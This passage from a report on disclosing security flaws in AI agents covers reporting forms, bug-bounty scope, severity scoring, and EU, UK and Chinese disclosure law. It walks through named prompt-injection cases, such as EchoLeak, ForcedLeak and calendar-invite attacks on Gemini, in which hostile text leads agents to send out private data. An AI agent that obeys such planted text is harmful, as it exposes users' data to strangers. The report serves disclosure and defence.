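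They named every product they tested, unlike the AgentScan team with its commercial agents. They also released the source code of their demonstration app, with harmless placeholder text, but withheld the working phishing pages and commands. Jin and colleagues were more cautious and released none of their attack texts. Before publication, they shared detailed findings with the developers of the agents they tested. Withholding the texts makes misuse harder, but it also prevents other researchers from checking whether the attacks still work on later versions of the agents.

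### Why agent flaws are harder to report

A conventional flaw can usually be exploited whenever the conditions are right. Invisible overlays are nearly as reliable, so a vendor would see the problem on the first attempt. Injected text is less predictable because the model may follow it in one run and ignore it in the next, and the agent may not even open the same pages. Jin and colleagues traced some of their failed attacks to an agent that changed its route between runs. An analyst who follows a reporter's instructions exactly could also find that the attack fails, and close the case.

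Reporters can also have difficulty identifying which version of an agent has the flaw. Someone who reports a flaw in an ordinary app can state its version number, but the model behind an agent often runs on a company's servers, where the company can replace it without telling users. Longpre and colleagues note that a flaw may no longer be reproducible once the company has changed such a service. The reporter then can't tell whether the company fixed the flaw, changed the model for some other reason, or left the flaw in place and it didn't appear in the retest by chance.

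AI developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the reporter accessed it and where the reporter was. The method of access matters because one model can appear on a website, in a developer interface and inside other companies' products, with different settings in each. Most of the reporting systems in their survey ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box.

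It can also be unclear who should receive the report. CERT/CC faced an extreme case when it published a note on machine-learning classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. Anyone can mislead a classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard method, by slightly changing its input. The inventors of gradient descent had no deployed product to fix, and CERT/CC could not list all the companies that used it.

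Flaws in phone agents are easier to report because the phone's maker and the agent's name are known. But a flaw may need fixes from as many as four companies. Including the reporter, that makes five parties and ten pairs who might need to talk, which is why CERT/CC warns against relying on one-to-one contact in large cases.

The same weakness may exist in products the reporter never tested. Reporters usually find a problem in one system and don't check whether other vendors share it, according to Lauren McIlvenny, who works on threat analysis at the institute that runs CERT/CC (Carnegie Mellon University, *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*). Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when their models could plausibly have the same flaw. If several phone brands use the same model, a reporter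 who tells only one brand may leave the others exposed.

### Proposals for a common AI flaw report

Spring and Householder (2021), researchers at CERT/CC, asked what would happen if flaws in machine-learning algorithms and trained models received CVE identifiers like other software flaws. They went through each stage of handling a flaw, from discovery to response, and noted that academics knew the algorithm flaws well but had no clear way to communicate them outside their own research community.

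In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee argued that AI needs its own disclosure process, with automated verification of reports and an independent panel to settle disputes. One reason for a panel is that an AI model's maker and a reporter can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the behaviour is a flaw. Participants in a trial at the DEF CON hacking conference that year received a description of the model's purpose and were asked for statistically valid reports, and an independent panel handled disputes. For agents, the statistical requirement may be the most useful part, since one recording of a successful attack doesn't show how often the attack works.

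A 2024 workshop on outside evaluation of AI also proposed standard reports for AI flaws, disclosure programmes at AI companies, and better infrastructure for sharing reports. Longpre, McIlvenny and others developed these proposals in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). Longpre and colleagues then surveyed 12 existing reporting systems to see how far they were from the proposals. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Three systems accepted anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations. Recipients said they needed to know whether a flaw was already public, but only Google's and CERT/CC's forms included that question.

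FLARE-AI, a system for reporting AI flaws, has six required fields and up to 30 in all. Reporters first say whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone could use it maliciously, and then see only the relevant questions. They get a file that other organisations' software can read, which they can download or send to several developers, coordinators and databases at once. According to Carnegie Mellon University, reports sent to CERT/CC through FLARE-AI reach specialists who can look for the same flaw in other vendors' products and issue CVEs.

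This would have spared Zhang and colleagues some of their search for contacts, though it can't make an absent maintainer answer. The system also wasn't designed specifically for phones. Google is the only phone maker among the organisations whose forms the survey covered. The 49 experts consulted came mainly from North America and Europe, while many phone agents come from China. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to measure whether the system leads to more reports or faster fixes.

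### An example report

Suppose a researcher finds that a message from a stranger can get a phone's preinstalled assistant to reveal the user's home address. The attack works in 7 of 10 trials. The table uses invented details to show what a good report might contain. It includes many of the categories that Longpre and colleagues used to compare reporting forms and adds some that matter for phones. The exact hostile message would go to the vendor in a confidential attachment.

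| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Device and build | Model K20, European version, build 16.0.3.112, security update of November 1, 2026 |
| Agent version | Assistant 5.2.1, default settings; the phone does not show which cloud model it uses |
| Date and place | November 16, 2026, 14:05 to 16:40 UTC, in Germany; start time of each trial attached |
| Attacker's access | Knows the victim's phone number; has no app on the phone and no permissions |
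| User's request | Summarise my new messages |
| Expected behaviour | The assistant summarises the messages and sends nothing |
| Observed behaviour | It finds the user's address in an older conversation and sends it to the stranger without asking |
| Success rate | 7 of 10, each from the same starting state; success means that the address arrived |
| Other three trials | Two normal summaries; one crash before the assistant opened the message |
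| Control | With a harmless message instead, 10 of 10 normal summaries |
| Harm | A stranger learns where the user lives; the user cannot take the message back |
| Evidence | Recordings of all 20 runs, made with test accounts and an invented address |
| Who may need to act | Device vendor, for letting the assistant send without approval; model provider, for following the message |
| Other products | Not tested; two other phones from the same maker have this assistant |
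| Suggested fix | Require approval before sending to anyone the user has not named |
| Publication | Not yet public; planned for February 15, 2027, 90 days after the report |

The exact times partly make up for the missing model version, since the vendor may be able to use them to check its server records for which model handled each run. The report should also mention the crash separately. It counts as a failed attack, but it doesn't show that the assistant resisted, because the assistant never read the message. The attack succeeded in seven of the nine runs in which the assistant read the message.

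If an attack succeeds in seven of ten independent trials, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%, at 95% confidence. At 35%, an analyst who tried the attack three times would have more than a one-in-four chance of seeing it fail every time. Ten tries would reduce that chance to about 1%, so the reporter should ask the vendor to run at least ten before rejecting the report.

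Checking the fix takes more work. Ten failed attacks in a row would show that something had changed, but not that the flaw was gone. To show with 95% confidence that the attack's success rate is below 5%, the vendor would need 59 failed attacks in a row. Those runs should also include reworded versions of the message, because a filter that blocks only the report's wording would pass a test that used only that wording.

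## How vendors judge, fix or decline reports

Suppose a phone maker's security response centre receives the report about the leaked home address, and its analysts reproduce the attack. They then have to decide whether the company treats this behaviour as a security flaw, how severe it is, whose software or model is responsible, whether it gets a CVE and whether the reporter gets paid. Security teams call this process triage. The decisions are partly independent, so a company may fix a flaw without paying for the report.

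Many AI companies have published little about how they judge reports. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. Of these, 36% had no public channel for reporting a flaw and 40% ran a bug bounty, which pays for valid reports. The rest accepted reports without paying or gave only a contact address. Only 48 of the 264 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

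### Which prompt injections count

The policies that do mention AI flaws are much more generous about some kinds than others. Piao and colleagues counted how often companies explicitly included or excluded each kind:

| Kind of flaw | Included | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without proper authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Jailbreaking (getting a model to break its own safety rules) | 3 | 8 |
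| Hallucination (false statements by a model) | 1 | 6 |

Companies accept flaws more readily when their policy defines them by result than when it names the technique. A hostile message that gets an agent to forward a login code belongs in both the first and third rows, so it would help to begin the report with the stolen code.

Google launched a reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, prompt injections were out of scope. Yet OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* lists two prompt injections among Google's examples of flaws that qualify. One gets Google Home to unlock a door, and the other sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker. Both accounts can be right if Google pays for reports of injections that make the assistant take an action, and treats those that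 only change its answer as content problems.

Google wants people to report content problems through the feedback button in each product. The company explains in *How we’re securing the AI frontier* that the button records the model version and the user's context, which its safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. Outside reporters often can't supply those details.

Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers the Copilot assistant on phones, in browsers and in Windows, similarly excludes prompt injections that have no security impact on anyone but the attacker. It also excludes attempts to extract the assistant's hidden instructions, and attacks that need "extensive or unlikely user actions".

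| What the hostile text achieves | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Changes only what the assistant tells the user | Content problem, no reward | Content problem, no reward |
| Sends the user's private data to an attacker | In scope | In scope |
| Acts on the user's account without permission | In scope | In scope |

Deciding how often an attack must work is harder. OpenAI accepts reports of hostile text making an agent take harmful actions or leak data, but only if the behaviour is reproducible at least 50% of the time. The address leak, which succeeded seven times in ten, would qualify.

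A threshold like this keeps analysts from spending time on flukes, but ten trials are too few to apply it reliably. An attack with a true success rate of 40% would still reach five successes in ten about 37% of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% would miss the threshold about 17% of the time. The threshold also excludes some attacks worth fixing. In Du and colleagues' tests, hostile WhatsApp messages worked about one time in nine. If that rate held outside the laboratory, an attacker who messaged a thousand people would hijack roughly 110 agents.

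Samsung has tightened its requirements for all reports, including conventional ones. Since September 9, 2026, it has required a working proof of concept that shows the attack succeeds and has a concrete security impact. Reports based only on reading the code are ineligible, and reports without a working demonstration earn no reward, according to Samsung's *Reward Policy Update*. When Samsung expanded its mobile reward programme, it announced that the programme covers its assistant, Bixby. In 2024, SamMobile reported that Samsung was starting a separate pilot for mobile AI security.

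The tightening is probably due in large part to the volume of reports. Samsung says it aims to concentrate its resources on high-impact flaws. *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, October 2026) describes how Google temporarily stopped taking product reports through its open-source programme after a sharp rise in automated submissions, many of which Google considered invalid. The pause did not apply to its AI programme, but anyone can now generate plausible reports about agents just as easily. Demanding a demonstration is a reasonable response, though it favours reporters who can afford the phone, the test accounts and the repeated trials.

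### Severity and rewards

In its severity table for AI systems, Microsoft rates a prompt injection as Critical if it can steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions as that user, without any action by the victim. Security researchers call this a zero-click attack. If the victim has to click something, the rating falls to Important.

The address leak would probably count as Critical on this scale, because the victim only asked for a summary of new messages, which is ordinary use, and never opened or approved anything the stranger sent. On a phone, it can be harder to tell whether the user approved an action. An agent that taps "accept" on a fake dialog has clicked on the user's behalf, and Microsoft's table does not cover clicks by an agent.

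A flaw's severity rating can also depend on the user's settings. The security firm Manifold found that any extension in the user's browser could hijack Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, and get it to read the user's Gmail. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that Manifold rated the flaw high by default and critical when the user had turned on "Act without asking" mode. A vendor that rates only the default setting will underestimate the danger to users who let the agent act without asking.

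Apart from Microsoft's own scale, vendors and researchers commonly use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each flaw out of 10. The score depends somewhat on who assigns it. ForcedLeak and ShareLeak are two attacks in which hostile text in a web form got an office agent to leak customer data. Noma Labs published ForcedLeak, which affected Salesforce, with a score of 9.4. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) reports a score of 7.5 for ShareLeak, which affected Microsoft. Differences between the products probably don't explain the whole gap.

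Google's payments depend on what the attack does and which product it affects. A report of an attack that changes a victim's account or data earns up to $20,000 for a flagship product and $15,000 for a standard one. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* lists the Gemini apps as flagship products. A report of an attack that steals sensitive data earns up to $15,000 for either kind of product. Bonuses for novelty and report quality can raise a single payment to $30,000, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

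Microsoft also advertises a maximum of $30,000, but that award is for conventional flaws that let an attacker run code. For a Critical flaw that lets an attacker manipulate a model's responses, it pays $2,000 to $8,000, depending on the quality of the report. If the same attack also qualifies as information disclosure, the reporter can receive up to $12,000, because Microsoft pays the highest award that applies.

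Only four of the 33 bounty programmes that Piao and colleagues found with public prices for AI flaws paid less for them than for most conventional flaws of similar severity. Nine paid more, and the other 20 used the same prices for both.

### Ownership and CVEs

A phone maker may agree that an attack is serious and still reject the report because another company made the faulty part. This happened with conventional flaws reported to Samsung's programme for the most serious exploits. Some researchers worked hard on attacks against Galaxy phones, then learned that their report was ineligible because the flaw was in a chip maker's code. Samsung acknowledged complaints that this was unfair, since researchers often can't tell in advance who wrote the code. It has extended the programme beyond its own components, but maintains that rewarding flaws in other companies' work is difficult.

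AI agents make it harder to decide who should fix a flaw, because the model provider may also be responsible. In its Copilot rules, Microsoft directs anyone who finds a flaw in an OpenAI model to report it to OpenAI, even when the model is running inside Copilot. Developers can usually locate a fault in a conventional component with a debugger. But when an assistant sends private data on a stranger's instructions, the product's maker and the model provider can each reasonably blame the other.

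Computer Weekly's *Microsoft expands bug bounty scheme to include third-party software* describes a policy for ordinary software called "in scope by default", under which Microsoft pays for serious flaws that affect its cloud services even if someone else wrote the code. A phone maker could adopt the same rule for preinstalled agents, accepting any report about an agent it ships and then working out with the model provider who should change what. This would cost the phone maker more, but unlike the reporter, it has a contract with its supplier.

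CVEs fit agents awkwardly because many fixes happen on servers, where customers have no version to check and no update to install, but vendors still issue them. Microsoft assigned one to ShareLeak and another to SearchLeak, a 2026 attack on its office assistant that the Cloud Security Alliance describes as a chain of three weaknesses. A web link could carry a command to the assistant, part of the answer loaded before a filter had checked it, and attackers could use Bing to get around a restriction on outside addresses. Microsoft rated the flaw critical. Only the first weakness concerned how the assistant took instructions, and the other two were familiar web security mistakes that a programmer can correct and test.

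### Two early cases, at Google and Microsoft

In *Invitation Is All You Need* (2025), Nassi, Cohen and Yair attacked Gemini through Google Calendar. The attacker needs only the victim's email address to send an invitation that contains hidden instructions. When the victim later asks Gemini about upcoming appointments, Gemini reads the invitation too. The researchers used this to open windows and switch on a boiler in a connected home. On a phone, they used it to start a video call and reveal the user's location.

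The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025 and published their findings in August, after the company had deployed defences designed for these attacks. They had rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high or critical risk, but lowered their estimates to between very low and medium once Google's defences were in place. These ratings are structured expert judgements and don't measure how often attacks succeed.

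The case seems to have helped Google decide what counts as a flaw. Eight months after the report, Google published an example in which an injected instruction unlocks a door through Google Home, which is close to what the researchers had shown. Despite the defences, SafeBreach later used incoming notifications to steer Gemini, and Google had to fix that route separately.

EchoLeak, the best-known case in an office product, is an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can search a company's mail and documents. The research team Aim Labs published it on June 11, 2025. According to Zenity, a security company, a specially written email could enter the material Copilot was working with and get it to send data out. The recipient did not have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw (CVE-2025-32711) on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

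Itay Ravia, the head of Aim Labs, told The Hacker News (2025) that EchoLeak was "the first zero-click AI vulnerability enabling data exfiltration". That is debatable, as Zenity points out that its own technology chief demonstrated a zero-click compromise of the same product at a conference in 2024, and that Johann Rehberger got a Bing assistant to leak data through images in June 2023. Zenity and Ravia's company both sell protection for AI systems and have an interest in being first. Ravia's warning that the weakness was not limited to Microsoft has held up better, since Salesforce had a version of it within months.

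### Three leaks through one Salesforce form

Salesforce sells software that companies use to keep records of customers and sales. Agentforce, its agent product, can look up those records and act on them. Many records come from a public web form where anyone can ask to be contacted, so a stranger can give the agent text to read by filling in the form. Three research teams found ways to steal customer data through it.

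| Attack | Published | How the data got out | Salesforce's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak (Noma Labs) | September 2025 | An image address on a domain that Salesforce still trusted | Corrected the list of trusted domains and blocked links to all others |
| PipeLeak (Capsule Security) | April 2026 | An email sent by the agent | Turned on human approval by default for agents' emails |
| SalesBleed (Zenity) | September 2026 | Lookups in the internet's address system, which got past the link block | Closed the gap in the link block |

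Noma Labs reported the ForcedLeak flaw to Salesforce on July 28, 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged it three days later, according to Nudge Security's timeline. Willison (2025), a software developer who has written about prompt injection for years, explains that Salesforce let the agent's interface load images only from a list of trusted domains, but one of those domains had expired. The researchers bought it and used it to receive the stolen data. Salesforce checked and corrected the list, then stopped the agent from producing links to untrusted addresses.

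That repair blocked the route by which data had left, but the agent could still mistake text in the form for instructions. In PipeLeak, Capsule exploited this to have the agent email the records with a tool it was allowed to use, so the attack needed no link.

SalesBleed exploited a gap in an earlier block on leaking data. Zenity reported it in June 2026, and Salesforce finished the fix on August 18, according to *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026). The fix took between 49 and 78 days, depending on when in June Zenity reported the flaw. Zenity published on September 24, more than a month after the fix. This went well by the usual standards of disclosure, but it was the third time in about a year that text a stranger entered in the same form had led to a leak.

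Microsoft dealt with a similar attack over the same period. Capsule reported ShareLeak on November 24, 2025, and Microsoft patched it 52 days later, on January 15, 2026. Claw Times reports that the patch did not fully stop data from leaking, but the evidence is weak. Waxell's *CVE-2026-21520* describes the leak as part of Capsule's original demonstration, in which data got out even though Microsoft's existing filters reacted to some outputs. Neither account clearly shows that anyone extracted data after January 15.

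### Filters, blocked exits and repaired causes

After a report like these, a vendor can add a filter that recognises the hostile text. This is quick, but an attacker may get past it by rewording, as Jin and colleagues' adaptive attacks suggest. A vendor can also block the route the data took, which stops any attack that depends on that route, however it is worded, but leaves other routes open. To repair the cause, the vendor would have to stop strangers' text from steering the agent, or make sure that an agent reading such text can't reach anything worth stealing. Zenity's researchers point to the same risk in any agent that reads outsiders' records, can show links or images, and has access to sensitive data.

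Shi reports in *When AI starts to take actions* that the security company DARKNAVY watched the cloud-side defences of one AI phone change over time. According to Shi, the changes made the phone somewhat less usable, but DARKNAVY still had a working attack in February 2026.

Conventional flaws are easier to resolve. Between 2022 and 2025, the security company Oversecured found 176 flaws in apps that Samsung preinstalls on its phones. According to its report, *176 vulnerabilities in Samsung preinstalled apps*, Samsung patched all of them and paid more than $200,000 in rewards, or about $1,100 per flaw. These apps closely resemble system-level agents in one respect, since both have privileges beyond those of ordinary apps.

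One of the flaws was in an app for testing cameras in the factory, which Samsung had left on phones for sale. The app didn't check who sent it commands, so a hostile app could use it to record video without asking for permission. Adding that check makes the same attack fail every time, and an analyst can confirm this in a minute. A single run can't confirm a fix for an agent that obeyed a message seven times in ten, because the attack sometimes failed before the fix too.

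Still, the 176 patches fixed individual flaws without changing the habits that produced them. Oversecured kept finding the same few patterns, such as forgotten test tools and services that skip permission checks. It had found more than 20 similar flaws in Xiaomi's phones in 2024. The contrast with Salesforce's form is therefore one of degree. Samsung could fix each flaw permanently, but new code kept introducing others. Salesforce closed two exits and then had to work on the first one again.

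Some flaws in agents resemble Samsung's. Claude for Chrome required a click before starting certain tasks but never checked that the click came from a person. An agent that opens a forged app because it doesn't check who made it has a similar problem. A vendor that receives a report of either flaw should fix it completely, and has little excuse for treating it as an unsolved problem of language models.

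### Why vendors decline reports

Piao and colleagues collected the reasons companies give in their policies for excluding AI flaws. Eight companies cited a lack of demonstrable impact, and seven regarded the behaviour as expected. Five excluded problems that reporters can't reproduce consistently, four accepted a low risk, and two said they could not patch the problem.

Several of these reasons make sense for jailbreaks. Google, for instance, objects that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. Someone who talks a chatbot into being rude has harmed nobody else. This argument doesn't apply when a stranger's message takes control of an agent on another person's phone.

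The answer "expected behaviour" is harder to pin down. Google's older *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* separates security flaws, which need a fix, from abuse risks, which are often "inherent to product features" and need protections that limit large-scale misuse. An assistant that can read and send messages has an inherent risk in this sense, and a vendor could describe almost any prompt injection that way. In 2025 Google moved AI abuse issues into its AI reward programme, where it now judges them alongside security flaws. This makes "expected behaviour" a harder answer to justify when private data has left the phone.

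The dispute over PipeLeak was about who was responsible for protecting against it. Salesforce first recommended that customers have a person approve the agent's actions, treating this as a safeguard they already had. Naor Paz, Capsule's chief executive, replied in VentureBeat that an agent whose every step needs approval is just a person clicking through the steps.

Both had a point, but Salesforce's position was weaker than it sounds, because a company that buys an agent to handle enquiries will usually keep the default settings. Salesforce evidently knew this, because its *Security Advisories* show that in August 2025 it had changed the confirmation setting for several other agent actions, such as cancelling an order, specifically because of prompt injection. After the publicity about PipeLeak, Salesforce told VentureBeat that it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and had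 turned on approval for emails by default.

Capsule retested and reported that the attack still worked on agents with custom topics, which customers set up themselves. According to Waxell, most business deployments are of this kind. Customers bear more of the responsibility for these agents. Microsoft took a similar view when it excluded flaws in a "user-created agent that has an insecure design or implementation" from a bounty for its office assistant that ran in February and March 2026. The exclusion is fair when a customer has overridden a safe default, but much less fair when the vendor's own building tool produces an unsafe agent unless the customer knows how to prevent it.

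Some vendors refuse to fix reported flaws. In February 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported that Anthropic had declined to fix a zero-click flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, add-ons for its desktop assistant.

A vendor's refusal to fix a flaw can still be useful to the reporter. It ends the wait and usually removes the main reason for keeping the details secret, since no fix is coming. If the reporter then publishes the details, users can at least decide whether to switch the feature off. When a vendor accepts a report and then does nothing, everyone knows less than they would after a refusal.

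### Reports that never become public

The published cases may make vendors look quicker and more cooperative than they are. Microsoft patched ShareLeak within 90 days, and Salesforce did the same with SalesBleed. But researchers usually wait for a fix before they publish, so a report that a vendor has ignored for a year is less likely to become public. Companies that sell protection for agents also reported most of the best-documented attacks. They have the staff to press a vendor for an answer and a commercial reason to publicize the result, unlike a student whose report of a flaw in a phone assistant goes unanswered.

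Google has published one of the few figures that include unsuccessful reports. According to its *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Google received over 140 reports in the first year it paid for reports of flaws in generative AI, and about one in six led a product team to make a change. The rest will have included duplicates, mistakes and attacks that Google judged too minor, but the figure does not separate them. Google says the rate was similar in its wider reward programme, so AI reports apparently fared no worse than others.

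The same year's rewards came to a little over $50,000, or about $360 for each report received. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* says that an invitation-only AI hacking event in Tokyo in April 2025 produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards. That is around $5,700 per report. Invited specialists presumably find better flaws, and Google may pay more generously at such events. Either way, the headline sums are a poor guide to what an uninvited reporter can expect.

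Silent fixes are missing too, since outsiders can't tell them from other changes on a vendor's servers. Even for conventional flaws in phones, CVEs give an incomplete count. Oversecured lists 36 of its 176 Samsung findings by CVE and documents the other 140 with its own descriptions, so a search by CVE would find about a fifth of them.

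## What the law requires of vendors and allows researchers

Vendors have mostly been free to decide how to respond to a report, but the European Union, the United Kingdom and China now regulate parts of the process. British law requires phone makers to publish a contact for reports. EU law requires them to tell the authorities about flaws that attackers are already using, and from December 2027 it will also require them to maintain a disclosure policy. Chinese law requires them to tell the government about flaws in their products within two days, whether or not anyone has exploited them.

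### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers hardware and software that companies supply commercially in the EU and that can connect to a device or network. This includes phones and agents that users install as apps. Free apps can count too, for instance if the maker demands personal data for purposes other than security or compatibility.

If nobody makes money from an open-source research framework, like those Zhang and colleagues attacked, its developers mostly don't have the duties of a manufacturer. A company that gives lasting support to an open-source project meant for commercial use may be a "steward". Stewards will need a security policy that encourages people to report flaws, but authorities can't fine them under the Act. A framework that exists only for research may have nobody with a legal duty to answer a report.

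The Act takes effect in stages:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Manufacturers report actively exploited flaws and severe incidents, and inform affected users | September 11, 2026 |
| Manufacturers run a disclosure policy, publish a contact address and fix flaws without delay | December 11, 2027 |
| Authorities can fine manufacturers up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | December 11, 2027 |

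As of December 2026, the Act does not yet require phone makers to have a disclosure policy. On a literal reading of its timetable, the EU-level fines for failing to report an exploited flaw are also a year away.

From December 2027, manufacturers will need a contact point that offers more than automated tools, so a support chatbot alone will not be enough. They will also have to provide free security updates, generally for at least five years, and publish a description of each flaw once they have fixed it, though they may delay this until users have had a chance to install the update. The Act does not specify how many days manufacturers have to fix a flaw, and bounties are optional.

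Manufacturers will also have to report a flaw in a component to whoever makes or maintains it. This should help with disputes over who is responsible for a flaw reported in an agent, because a phone maker that blames a supplier's software would have to pass the report on to that supplier.

Most of these duties will not apply to phones placed on the market before December 11, 2027, unless the maker substantially modifies them afterwards. Schutzwerk's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), a security firm's summary of the European Commission's guidance, says that whether a change is substantial depends on its effect, not on the version number or the amount of new code. An update that lets an old phone's assistant operate other apps could well qualify, since it gives the phone a new purpose and attackers a new way in.

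### When the 24-hour clock starts

The duty to report flaws covers only those that are "actively exploited", meaning there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw on a system without the owner's permission. The Act's preamble exempts flaws that people find through good-faith testing, so a researcher's report doesn't by itself oblige the vendor to tell any EU authority. Citing Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, Schutzwerk adds that even a published attack doesn't count as active exploitation until someone has seen it in use.

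Once a manufacturer becomes aware of active exploitation, it has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. Severe incidents, such as an intruder adding malicious code to the manufacturer's update system, have the same first two deadlines, but the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification.

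Manufacturers file notifications through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Each notification goes to a national computer security incident response team and normally to ENISA at the same time. The reporting duty covers phones already on sale, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that it continues after the maker stops supporting a product.

The Commission's non-binding guidance treats a manufacturer as aware of an exploited flaw once an initial assessment gives it reasonable certainty. A customer's complaint or a news story therefore obliges the manufacturer to investigate promptly, but the 24 hours for reporting start only when it reaches that certainty, which leaves room for delay. cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) points out that ENISA's platform doesn't yet record when a manufacturer became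 aware, so the manufacturer's own records have to show it.

Hijacked agents may seldom produce the evidence that triggers a vendor's reporting deadline. In Jin and colleagues' tests, they usually still finished the user's task, so a victim might see no reason to complain. The phone's records could show only that the agent sent a message from the user's account, which it also does in normal use. A vendor that doesn't record what its agent read before acting will struggle to distinguish a hijacking from normal use.

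The reporting system creates a security risk because it collects details of flaws that attackers are using and vendors may not have fixed. cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) calls the resulting registry an extraordinary target. National teams can delay sharing a notification with other countries if there are security reasons to do so, for example while a coordinated disclosure is under way.

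### Agents whose model runs in the cloud

The Act treats remote processing, such as the work of a cloud model, as part of the product if the product would lose one of its functions without it and if the manufacturer developed the software, or had it developed under its responsibility. It doesn't matter who owns the servers. The test gives different answers for different agents:

| How the agent gets its model | Is the cloud model part of the regulated product? |
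|---|---|
| The phone maker developed the model and runs it on its own servers | Very probably |
| The phone maker developed the model and runs it on rented servers | Very probably, though the rented infrastructure is not |
| The phone maker licenses another company's general-purpose model | Probably not; the maker must assess its risks as it would a component's |
| The user reaches the agent only through a website | Usually not |

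The last answer is based on the law firm Orrick's summary of the guidance, *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The summary explains that software running only on remote servers regularly falls outside the Act.

The third arrangement matters most for phones, since many makers don't train their own models. If a licensed model follows instructions in a stranger's message and the agent sends out the user's address, the model provider may have no duty under the Act for the model itself. The phone maker is still responsible for an agent that can send private data without approval, and can't dismiss the report just because the model made the mistake. If the provider won't change the model, the phone maker may have to restrict the agent.

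Two companies can also have duties for the same agent. Google distributes Gemini under its own name, so it would probably count as the manufacturer of the Gemini app on a Samsung phone, while Samsung is the phone's manufacturer.

The legal effect of replacing the model behind an agent is less clear. A new model can change how the agent responds to hostile text without any update to the phone. If the model is part of the product, a large enough change could be a substantial modification. Orrick reports that the Commission may issue further guidance on how the Act interacts with the EU's AI Act.

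### The UK's rule on contacts

The UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 requires less. Its security regulations took effect on April 29, 2024, and apply to consumer products that can connect to the internet, including phones. Manufacturers must publish at least one contact for reports of security problems and state when reporters can expect an acknowledgement and further updates. They must make this information available to anyone in English, free of charge and without asking for personal details.

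The regulations cover preinstalled software, so a phone maker must accept reports about a system-level agent. They set no deadline for a fix and let manufacturers choose their own response times. A manufacturer could acknowledge a report on the schedule it chose, call the behaviour expected and close the case without breaking this rule.

A required contact address would fill a gap that Piao and colleagues found at many AI companies, but the British rule doesn't cover companies that supply a model without selling a connected product.

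### China's two-day rule

China's Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities took effect on September 1, 2021. They apply to companies in China that provide hardware or software, including many makers of agent phones. A provider that learns of a flaw in its product must verify it and report it within two days to a platform run by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The report covers the affected product and version, the technical nature of the flaw and the harm it could do. If the flaw is in a supplier's component, the provider must also tell the supplier immediately.

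Two days is very little time to verify an attack that only sometimes works, so the ministry could receive a report of a flaw the vendor doesn't yet understand.

The regulations encourage researchers to report flaws to the vendor. Researchers may not publish a flaw before the vendor has a remedy, unless they assess the need for early publication with the vendor and go through the authorities. They also may not release tools for exploiting the flaw, exaggerate its danger, or give unpublished details to organisations or individuals abroad other than the product's provider. A researcher in China who gets no answer from a vendor therefore can't simply turn to CERT/CC in the United States.

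The law's stated purpose is to prevent security risks and bring order to how people find, report, fix and publish flaws. This reasoning has some merit, because early reports can help a government warn operators of important systems, and the ban on early publication denies attackers a ready-made method.

Critics worry that the Chinese government will use reported flaws before vendors fix them. In a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how reports could pass from the ministry's platform to bodies connected with China's Ministry of State Security, which runs intelligence operations. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rules probably contributed to Chinese state hackers' growing use of previously unknown flaws. The route for sharing reports is better documented than the use of those reports in attacks. A rise in such attacks after 2021 could have other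 causes, and outsiders can rarely show where a hacker learned of a flaw.

The EU also collects reports of unfixed flaws, but its mandatory reporting starts with flaws that attackers already know about. China's system covers flaws known only to a researcher and a vendor, which are much more valuable to an intelligence agency because nobody is defending against them.

### What researchers risk

Computer-misuse laws generally forbid accessing a system without permission. A researcher who attacks an agent on their own phone, with their own accounts and invented data, faces fairly low legal risk. The risk grows when the attack reaches a company's servers or another person's account, which can easily happen if the agent's model runs remotely.

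Legal protection for security researchers varies by country. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, as passed, contains no specific defence for good-faith security research. In the United States, the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors in May 2022 not to bring charges over such research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but companies can still sue. The European Union acknowledges in the preamble to its Cyber Resilience Act that researchers could face criminal and civil liability in some member states, but it only encourages governments to protect them. Under a binding article, notifying the authorities under the Act does not in itself increase a person's liability, but this protection does not cover the testing that came before.

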